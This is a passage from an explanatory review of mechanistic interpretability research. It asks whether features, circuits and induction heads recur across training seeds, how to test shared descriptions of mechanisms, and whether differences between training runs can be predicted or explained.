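Many unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. You can describe a position on a flat field by its distance north and east, or equally well by using axes turned 45 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders behave this way, using artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Across training runs, the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. The autoencoders still recovered some of the structure that the 20 features shared.

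In GPT-2, the space spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features also closely matched the space spanned by another's. However, two such spaces would overlap a good deal by chance, because each has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one autoencoder worked about as well on the others, which is stronger evidence.

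A control experiment applied the same procedure to a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Far fewer features were stable than in the trained model, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score highly. Stability was therefore a better sign than a high explanation score that a network had been trained.

How much the features vary depends on the tool. An older autoencoder design had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but its reconstructions captured 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. With more training, the share of unstable features in the main design fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

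Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that if models build their representations from a fixed set of features, small autoencoders should find the most common ones and larger autoencoders should add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. In autoencoders with around 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger size, up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% were shared by autoencoders trained on different data. These experiments varied size and data instead of the seed, but the theory fits the finding that unstable features are rarer.

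### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* proposes a remedy for circuits that depend on the choice of examples:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, and search for the circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, such as 95%, after allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if it is absent from more than that share.
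4. Leave the undecided components out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, each decision to keep or rule out a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the usual values in the image experiments, the guarantee covers a change of just one example. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise this to 59, but the remaining 1% would have to be enough to find a circuit.

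Leaving out undecided components also made the circuits smaller. For the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one, and both were always correct. In an image network, certified circuits were also more accurate than ordinary ones (95% against 83%).

The guarantee does not cover changes to the scoring method or retraining of the network. It also does not solve non-identifiability. If a search always picks the first of two interchangeable heads, that head can be certified even though the other would work just as well.

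### Comparing networks against a baseline

Critics can't treat low overlap between circuits from two training runs as proof of different mechanisms, because some of the disagreement would appear even if they analyzed the same network twice. This noise is also a problem for those who say that explaining one deployed model is enough, since a single analysis can't show which of the circuit's edges would reappear in a second one.

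Both sides need to know how much repeated analyses of one network disagree. The design that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for word frequency would also work for seeds. Researchers would train several networks and analyse each one several times, with fresh examples and the same settings throughout. After matching up heads or features across networks, they would compare the average overlap within a network with the average overlap between networks:

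effect of retraining = J(within) − J(between)

If agreement averaged 0.56 between analyses of the same network and 0.50 between analyses of different networks, most of the disagreement would come from the analysis. The same check is needed for autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same copy of Pythia-160M share only 42% of their features, so a 40% overlap between autoencoders trained on two different networks would be weak evidence that the networks differ.

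A noisy method can hide real differences between networks, so a small gap does not prove that the networks are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculated that they needed two to five analyses per condition to reliably detect gaps as small as theirs. Researchers would also need to check that the method detects a difference in a case where they know the mechanisms differ.

This kind of noise cannot explain all the differences researchers have found between training runs. Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns and Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' activity, so neither had to search for a circuit, and repeating the analysis should give nearly the same scores. The circuit sizes that He and colleagues reported are less certain. With 2,048 pairs of prompts, a success rate of 90.5% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a new sample of prompts could put the same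 network below their 90% mark.

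## At what level of description do mechanisms recur?

Some differences between training runs remain after researchers allow for relabelled parts and noisy methods. A defender of interpretability can accept these differences and still generalise, by describing the networks at a level where they are alike. Two cars may have no interchangeable parts, yet a mechanic who understands gearboxes can work on both. McCracken and colleagues argued this way when they grouped the clock and pizza mechanisms under one abstract algorithm.

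### Motifs

In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that the same abstract patterns kept appearing in the circuits of image networks. They called these patterns motifs, a term biologists use for wiring patterns that recur in networks of genes or nerve cells. Understanding a motif makes it easier to understand every circuit that contains it.

One motif is equivariance. Curve detectors come in families whose members detect the same curve at different orientations. Simpler detectors with a similar orientation excite each member, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the curve, so a researcher who knows the weights for one orientation can predict them for the others.

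Another motif is "unioning over cases". In one image network, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because the network could have done something much simpler, such as looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

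Olah later distinguished motifs, which repeat within a network, from universality, which is repetition across networks. Finding equivariance in fifty circuits of one network therefore doesn't show that it would appear after retraining. Olah and colleagues expected motifs to matter more than individual circuits in the long run, once researchers understood enough circuits well. Olah compares this to programming, where few people write machine code but programmers can fall back on it to check a higher-level claim.

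### Induction heads

The best-supported example of a recurring mechanism in language models is the induction head. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's probability. Because the tokens were random, a model couldn't continue the sequence by remembering which words usually go together.

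Induction heads formed in models of every size with more than one layer, and never in one-layer models. They appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

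Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when the heads form. If B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens, then

training steps needed ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the text length cuts it by about 35%. Model size made no significant difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. When Aoyama and colleagues converted steps into tokens, the predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. Part of that correlation is automatic, because both values include the number of tokens per step, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The comparison between seeds doesn't have this problem. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six combinations of settings with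 two more seeds each, and the heads formed at nearly the same point every time.

Induction heads form only under some training conditions. They did not form when texts were 16 tokens or shorter. Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the token that followed it the first time followed it again. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, heads formed if this reliability was at least 30%, but not if it was 10% or 20%. At 10% reliability, heads did not form no matter how common recurrences were.

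The training texts that contribute most to induction heads also seem to be largely the same across seeds. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranked training samples by their influence on these heads and found that the top samples overlapped heavily between seeds. Adding these samples to the training data had a stronger effect than adding control texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens.

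### Five axes of correspondence

"Induction heads recur" can mean that heads in different models do the same job, sit in the same place in the network, or form at the same point in training. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott separates five axes along which mechanisms in different models could correspond, each supporting a different form of claim.

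| Axis | What the mechanisms have in common | Form of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | All of these models have heads that do X |
| Developmental | When they form | Heads that do X form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their depth as a share of the network | Heads that do X are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | Heads that do X come one layer after heads that do Y |
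| Configurational | Their region of weight space or activation space | Heads that do X have weights in region R |

Two heads could do the same job but form at different times, so a claim on one axis doesn't imply a claim on another. Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Trott's causal test for it is that knocking out each mechanism should change its model's behaviour in a similar way. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that two mechanisms are the same, and disagreement can be informative if it tracks some other difference between the models.

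Trott counts induction heads as meeting four of the five criteria. They do the same job in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths and work with previous-token heads. The last similarity, on the relational axis, follows from the usual definition of an induction circuit, which already includes a previous-token head. Trott knew of no research on the fifth criterion, the configurational axis.

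Trott also suggests why induction heads recur, which could help researchers choose other candidates. Induction heads operate on tokens, the units a language model works with, and directly help predict the next one. Their function does not depend on a category that humans brought to the analysis. The operation is also simple enough for a model to reuse, by matching tokens that are similar instead of identical.

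### When previous-token heads form, and where

Trott tried out the framework on previous-token heads, which ought to be an easy case because they are so simple and so useful. If A(i, j) is the attention that a head pays from token i to token j, its score on a sentence of n tokens is

score = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.14 on a 20-token sentence. Trott calculated the scores on sentences from ten English stories, for nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), at 16 points in training.

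The timing was consistent. In all four sizes, each network's highest score began to rise around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and nearly always between steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. The rise and fall of the highest score correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes.

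These correlations mostly reflect when the rise began, because most of the 16 points came from the first 1,000 steps, when scores were still low. Correlation also doesn't depend on the height of a curve, so two networks whose best heads peak at 0.5 and 0.9 could still correlate perfectly. Larger models did have higher peaks, and their scores started to rise slightly earlier and climbed faster. Model size could therefore be used to partly predict these differences.

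Positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split for word-sense heads in these networks, which fits the suspicion that the word-sense heads are largely previous-token heads. Across model sizes, scores loosely tended to peak in the middle layers and fall in the later ones.

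Trott points out that the study measured attention and did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. It therefore supports a claim about how heads that look like previous-token heads develop, but does not show whether they all have the same function. Findings about these heads also might not generalize to other mechanisms, because almost any model that predicts text will benefit from attending to the previous token, and few other operations are so simple.

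### Changing the unit of explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing what counts as the mechanism when one description of it varies between seeds and another stays the same. The first of its five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms is that researchers should treat their unit of explanation, whether a neuron, a feature, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis. A method that looks for important heads will usually find some, so finding them doesn't show that heads are the right unit.

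Under the fifth principle, researchers return to that hypothesis at the end of an analysis. They vary the seed, the training stage or the model size, look for what stays invariant, and revise the unit accordingly. They might keep the original unit, move to a more abstract one, or conclude that several levels each capture part of the mechanism. Hu and colleagues cite two cases where the higher level was more stable: the procedure that Tigges and colleagues tracked as the heads involved changed, and the subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found behind unstable features. For Trott's results, applying the principle would mean replacing "head 2 in layer 3" with "a head that attends to the previous token and forms at around step 1,000".

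Two of the other principles limit what an invariant can show. What researchers observe depends on how they measure it, so an invariant may come from the measurement. Showing that a part matters also does not show what it does. Even if removing a head harms performance in every seed, the heads removed could do different jobs in different seeds. Other parts of a network can compensate for a missing head, so the size of the harm is an imperfect guide to what the head normally contributes.

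Another weakness of the search for invariants is that it cannot fail, because someone who keeps dropping details will eventually reach a description that fits every network.

### The triviality objection

Any two networks that solve the same task fit the description "it reads the input and produces the right answer", but this doesn't explain how either network works. A supporter of shared patterns has to show that a proposed pattern explains more than this.

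More detailed descriptions can be empty too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined a common way of testing whether a network follows an algorithm. One possible algorithm for the "Mary and John" task has a variable that records whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned, and then answers with the other person. Researchers test it as follows:

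1. Train a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back.
2. Run the network on two prompts, and use the map to move the variable's value from one run to the other.
3. Check whether the network's answer changes in the way the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The main assumption is that the activations still contain all the information in the input. A flexible enough map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and set activations that make the network output that answer, so the researchers credit the network with computation done by the map.

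The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues did find such maps in experiments on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. They achieved perfect accuracy even with networks that still had their random initial weights and could not do the task. When they allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them, the 410-million-weight model came close to a perfect match only after it had learned the task.

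So the test is informative if researchers restrict the map. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much to restrict it, because networks may encode some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it.

Olah describes a simpler version of the problem. In an image network, the layer just before the dog-head detectors contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A classifier trained on that layer can predict dog heads very accurately by combining these, even though the layer has no dog-head detector. Olah works upwards from small parts because researchers who start with a plausible high-level idea can easily find evidence for it even when it is wrong.

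### How much a looser description gives up

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that whether networks work the same way depends on the level of description. The more abstract an interpretation is, the more networks implement it, and the less it reveals about any one of them.

They also propose a way to compare two networks without first working out what either does. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its performance on the task. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the variant is closer only half the time, the networks are indistinguishable by this measure and score 1. If the variant is always closer, they score 0.

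Sun and Toneva calibrated the score on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates. They built 100 networks to run each program. Pairs of networks that ran the same program scored high. Pairs that ran different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01.

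The description "it sorts the list" is therefore true of 400 of these networks and excludes the 200 that look for duplicates, while "it detects complete lists" is true of all 600. Wu and colleagues encountered the same trade-off between looser and fuller explanations of networks trained on S₅.

### Two tests for a shared description

A shared description should tell us something about the next network that we would not otherwise have known. Two requirements follow:

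1. It predicts the effect of an intervention, or an error, in a network trained from a seed that nobody used to find the description.
2. It excludes at least one other way of doing the task.

A description of a mechanism needs to both rule out alternatives and predict what happens in networks trained from other seeds. A complete list of one network's weights rules out nearly every alternative but predicts little about other seeds. The claim that removing all the attention heads will ruin performance is correct for every seed, but it would be true whatever the heads were doing.

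Bayes' rule explains why both matter:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the description is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

With an unrestricted map, a match is certain whether or not the network follows the algorithm, so finding one doesn't change the odds that it does. For a match to be evidence, researchers need a prediction that would probably fail if the network worked in some other way. One check is to apply the same description to an untrained network, where it ought to fail.

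A description can be adequate for one purpose but not for another. "The network adds rotations" predicts that removing the rotations will destroy the network's accuracy, whatever the seed, but as the example modulo 7 showed, it doesn't predict which errors are most likely.

### Induction heads under the two tests

Calling a mechanism an induction head clearly rules out some alternatives, such as a memorised table of common word pairs, which could continue familiar phrases but would be useless on random tokens.

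Other kinds of language model provide a real example of an excluded solution. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) examined a task where a model sees a list of paired items and must then give the partner of one of them. Transformers learned to use induction to link each pair as it appeared in the text. Several state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention, seemed to work out the link only at the final position, in a single layer. Architectures with similar accuracy could still differ in this way, so "it uses induction" is a more informative description than "it recalls the right item".

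The account also made a risky prediction about an intervention. An ordinary transformer needs two layers for induction, because a previous-token head has to come first. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Each token has a key, a list of numbers that later tokens use to decide whether to attend to it. They let each head blend every key with the one before it:

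new key = s · (this token's key) + (1 − s) · (previous token's key)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If induction produces the sudden improvement in using earlier text, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it sooner. Both happened.

This result also helps identify the right unit of explanation. The operation of finding a token by its predecessor and copying it can recur without the standard pair of heads in different layers, which the modified one-layer models cannot contain. Mamba, a state space model, also appears to perform induction without that pair, using short convolutions that blend each position with the few before it.

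The account also predicts errors. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, so a model with induction heads should wrongly predict "Dursley" a third time. Olsson and colleagues found that models did get worse at predicting "Potter" during the period when the heads formed. But any mechanism that copies earlier continuations would make this mistake, so the result supports copying in general more than induction heads specifically.

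Ablations give more specific evidence. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement in prediction that came from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had defined these heads by their behaviour on random tokens, so this effect on ordinary text did not follow from the definition.

The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations. They acknowledge that something else developing at the same time, such as a general ability to combine the work of different layers, might produce both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues also note later research that attributes learning from examples in a prompt to a different kind of head. There is less evidence from repeated seeds of one recipe than from different recipes, because the three-seed comparison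 covers when the heads form, not what happens when researchers remove them. Induction heads pass both tests as a mechanism for continuing repeated text in small transformers, but the claim that they account for most in-context learning in large models has not yet passed.

### A weaker case

The procedure for the "Mary and John" task, in which the network suppresses the repeated name and copies the other one, is less secure. It partly restates the task, because the right answer is by definition the name that isn't repeated.

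The description "suppressing the repeated name" excludes some solutions if it means that the network passes along the identity of that name. A network could instead pass along the order of the names, as in the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues tested. It would record that the giver was the second person mentioned and answer with the first. Using a linear map, they found a good match for this algorithm in a trained Pythia model, so it is a serious alternative.

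The five-seed experiment by He and colleagues can't separate the two accounts. Changing which name is repeated changes both the identity of the repeated name and its place in the order, so both accounts predict the same switch from "Mary" to "John". The results do pass the first test for a more modest claim, that a head in layer 8 and another one or two layers later carry most of the answer. Someone who had studied one of the five networks could have predicted roughly where to intervene in the others, but not what the signal meant.

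Comparisons between model families also depend on the level of description. Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies that found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. Their own scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But models in the same family are also trained on the same kind of data, which could make their representations similar for reasons unrelated to the task. Both families would count as having the same mechanism if it were described only as "suppress one name and copy the other".

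A better experiment would move the signal between prompts with different names. Suppose researchers take the signal from a prompt in which Bob, mentioned after Alice, is the giver, and insert it into a prompt in which Mary, mentioned first, gives a drink to John. If the signal carries order, the model should switch its answer from "John" to "Mary". If it carries identity, it should suppress "Bob", who isn't in the new prompt, so the model has no reason to switch to "Mary". Researchers could make the prediction from one seed and test it on the other four.

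## Can the differences between training runs themselves be explained?

Researchers can also try to explain the differences between seeds, rather than average over them or find a description that hides them. A full theory of a training recipe would specify which mechanisms the recipe can produce, how often each one arises, and what determines which one arises in a given run. The networks trained on S₅ provide a partial example, because the number of vectors a representation needs correlated with how often the networks learned it across 50 seeds.

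Biderman and colleagues give a similar answer to people who think training is too random for theory. Scientists successfully use statistics to study random processes in thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics.

### Which outcomes are possible, and how common are they?

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that could usually add the longer numbers and those that usually could not.

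As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Some seeds succeeded even at smaller sizes, but someone who trained only one network per size would probably see a sudden jump and might conclude that smaller networks can't learn the task. Networks with only one layer failed on the longer numbers however wide they were.

Averages across runs can also mislead. Over part of the range of network sizes, larger networks had lower average accuracy on a counting task because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs did not get worse.

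Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to random values and continued training. They did this 80 times for each mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, the copies of the half-billion-weight model split into two clusters. Copies in one cluster scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while those in the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With the same data, all 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around 25% or better. Because the copies shared all their earlier layers, the experiment leaves out most of the variation that training from scratch would produce.

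Two clusters of scores could also be strong and weak versions of one mechanism. A grammar task gives better evidence that runs learn different rules. The networks had to turn statements into questions, and every training example of this fitted two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The cat who doesn't purr does sleep", the first rule gives the correct question, "Does the cat who doesn't purr sleep?", while the second gives "Doesn't the cat who purr does sleep?" With one mix of training data, most of the 80 six-layer networks followed the correct rule every time, but some never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently.

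In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Victoria Li, Jenny Kaufmann and colleagues studied a similar choice in 270 small transformers that judged strings of brackets. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones, counting from the left. The string "())(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. The two rules gave the same answer for every training string, and all the networks learned to classify such strings with at least 99% accuracy.

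Li and colleagues trained 15 networks with each of 18 combinations of settings, then tested them on unfamiliar strings for which the rules gave different answers. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer networks classified these strings by their first bracket alone, and the others counted brackets. With weight decay, all the one-layer networks counted brackets.

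Li and colleagues suspect that this difference arises because the first-bracket rule is left over from early training and weight decay removes it. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had appeared to go through a first-bracket phase, which fits this account. For this very simple case, we know which two rules are possible, roughly how often each arises, and one setting that changes those frequencies. We still don't know what decides between the rules in a given run, so we can't predict which of the 30 networks without weight decay would keep the first-bracket rule.

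### Connecting internal differences to behaviour

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar strings from its attention on familiar ones. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, attended differently to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones than to other positions. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

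They then tested the predictor on networks they hadn't used to fit it. The table shows the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Information used | Random selection of new networks | Networks with settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
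| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, knowing them was more useful than looking inside the network, so much of the variation among the 270 networks came from how they were trained. Attention became more useful when the settings were new.

A second experiment isolates the seed better. Li and colleagues analysed 79 networks trained on the question task with the same settings, and looked for a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary. This predictor scored 0.76, but it improves only slightly on a simple guess. The error rates they report imply that 53 of the 79 networks mostly followed the correct rule, so always guessing that rule would be right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for guessing from the head.

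The heads may also be symptoms of a rule rather than parts of the mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues ablated the heads in the bracket networks by making all attention uniform. Networks with heads that always picked out the offending positions got worse at applying the nesting rule, while networks with heads whose preference depended on the last bracket got better at it. This contrast appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When they used familiar strings, as in the prediction test, ablation tended to make both types of network worse at applying the rule. In the question networks, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

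Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour is worthwhile even if the predictor plays no causal role. That is reasonable when the goal is to anticipate a network's likely errors. Explaining why two seeds produce different networks requires more, because a predictor can identify which networks differ without showing what caused the difference.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the difference in the loss landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and its loss is the height. Training moves the network downhill. A basin is a low region that a network can't leave in a straight line without climbing.

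Researchers studied copies of BERT that had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A network that only checks for shared words would accept both. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial random values of a new final layer and the order of the training data. They did similarly well on ordinary examples, but some did much better than others on sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shared words.

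Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on these pairs and blended their weights two at a time. Blends within each group kept a low loss on ordinary examples, but blends across the groups tended to have a higher loss, known as a barrier. Li and Shen's experiment showed that relabelled parts can also create such a barrier, but that explanation is less likely here because every copy began with the same pretrained weights. When Juneja and colleagues grouped all the copies by the barriers between them, the groups predicted performance on the difficult pairs. They found similar links for recognising paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

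Both basins contained networks that used shortcuts. Networks in the larger one were more sensitive to sentence structure, but tended to make a different mistake, accepting a clause as true because it appeared in the first sentence. An example of this mistake is inferring "The dog barks" from "If the dog barks, the cat hides".

More training did not reliably remove the difference. In the paraphrase task, networks near the boundary between the two basins sometimes drifted towards the one whose networks generalised better, but those near the centre of either basin became more firmly separated. Juneja and colleagues suggest that researchers could therefore detect a network's eventual strategy early in training.

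Biderman and colleagues combine these results into one account, in which training runs fall by chance into clusters with different basins and mechanisms. The account is plausible, but none of the three studies examined clusters, basins and mechanisms in the same networks. For example, Juneja and colleagues did not identify any circuits, so networks in different basins might have different mechanisms or use the same parts to different degrees.

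### Predicting which circuit will win

A stronger explanation would predict from the initial weights which mechanism will form. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, using a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer. The model received four pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one pair, and had to output that pair's second token.

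An induction circuit can solve this with any two of the three heads, the earlier one looking back and the later one matching. Each operation, including reading out the result, has an adjustable strength, and some circuits share an operation:

| Circuit | Looking back | Matching | Reading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

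Musat and colleagues trained the network with several thousand seeds:

1. They drew the initial values of β and β″ at random between 0 and 0.6, and set the other five strengths to zero.
2. They trained the network, allowing only the seven strengths to change.
3. They rebuilt the trained network three times, keeping one circuit and removing the others.
4. They declared the circuit with the lowest loss the winner.

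The initial strength of a circuit's own parts seemed to only partly predict whether it would win. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its β″ was large. But a large β seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use β. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both a large β and a large β″, although β″ is part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

Musat and colleagues suggest that this happens because some competing circuits also help each other grow. The two circuits that start in layer 1 share α, so they can grow together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it needs the same heads for different jobs. A large β″ may therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and let the one in layers 1 and 2 win. On a map of the starting values, the region where the circuit in layers 2 and 3 won had sharp boundaries, while the boundary between the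 other two circuits' regions was gradual.

In this experiment, two initial values largely determined the winner. However, Musat and colleagues found the map by training the networks rather than calculating the result in advance, and they do not report how often it predicts the winner for a new seed. They also used a considerably simplified network, which had no MLPs, heads that passed on information through fixed connections, and most of the relevant strengths set to zero at the start. An ordinary network starts with random values everywhere, so many more quantities could affect the outcome.

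An experiment on a two-layer network suggests that the simplification has some merit. Musat and colleagues trained the network without restricting it to a few strengths, then described its weights using 28 possible operations. Only four grew appreciably, three for induction and one for recalling memorised pairs. Training only those four gave similar results.

Their theory also describes how the data affect the competition between induction and memory. Once the network has memorised the usual partners of common tokens, the training signal that builds the induction circuit shrinks to roughly this fraction of its former size:

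fraction = r + (1 − r) · v

Here r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and v is the share of the other questions where a common token has an unusual partner. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This helps explain why induction forms later under some recipes than others, but not why two seeds of the same recipe differ.

Researchers have made more detailed predictions for even simpler networks. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) describes networks with 4, 16 or 64 hidden neurons, trained 20 times at each width. Each neuron first turned towards one of two directions, depending on the sign of its initial outgoing weight, and grew later. The paper's theory used the initial weights to predict the unequal amounts that the neurons would contribute to the final solution.

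Part of that approach may carry over to modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that when the initial weights are small enough, each neuron's early development depends almost entirely on its own weights. A researcher could then predict this early stage for each neuron separately, without calculating how all the neurons interact.

### How long do traces of initialisation last?

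Predictions from the initial weights can work only if training preserves some trace of them. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this in networks that classify small photographs. They multiplied the random initial weights by different amounts, trained ten seeds at each scale, and compared the results:

memory of scale = highest average accuracy − lowest average accuracy

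With a simple optimizer (plain stochastic gradient descent) and a low learning rate, the memory was 26.5 percentage points. Accuracy on new photographs, averaged over the seeds at each scale, fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks classified more than 99.5% of their training photographs correctly. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the gap.

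Other training recipes removed most of the gap. It was 4.3 points with Adam and 0.0 points with a well-tuned version of gradient descent that used a higher learning rate and weight decay, among other changes. The tuned version also reached 94.2% accuracy.

Das and colleagues argue that the number of passes through the data is the wrong way to measure forgetting. Weight decay shows why. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ), apart from whatever the data do to it. After many steps, the share of the initial value that remains is about

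e^(−λ × sum of the learning rates)

When η and λ are both 0.01, about 37% remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. At a tenth of that learning rate, the same decline takes ten times as many steps.

Das and colleagues averaged over seeds at each scale, so their result does not show that seeds stop mattering in well-trained networks. Training could erase the effect of the initial weights' scale and still leave the circuit that those weights made more likely. Three-layer bracket networks trained with weight decay still split between the two rules, so weight decay does not always remove differences between seeds.

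### What would count as success?

A distribution over mechanisms is general knowledge, even though the mechanisms differ between runs. For example, the prediction that about 60% of one-layer networks trained without weight decay will use the first bracket applies to networks nobody has trained, and new runs could refute it. Such a distribution can also help developers choose a training recipe that makes an undesirable mechanism rarer.

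Explaining the differences is difficult because it takes many training runs. If we treat the 30 one-layer networks as independent, 18 cases are compatible with a true share of roughly 40% to 77%. Rare mechanisms require even more runs. A mechanism that arises in 1% of runs has a 45% chance of never appearing in 80 runs, because 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45. Researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is feasible for tiny transformers but not for the largest language models, and the evidence so far comes from small networks or from larger ones that researchers only partly reset. Li and colleagues expect chance to matter less in larger models, but still to matter.

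A distribution also doesn't reveal which mechanism a particular network has. Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly difficult signs of progress: predicting a property before training ends, correcting training when it is going wrong, and designing a recipe that reliably produces the desired property. They warn that prediction alone is not enough, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it.

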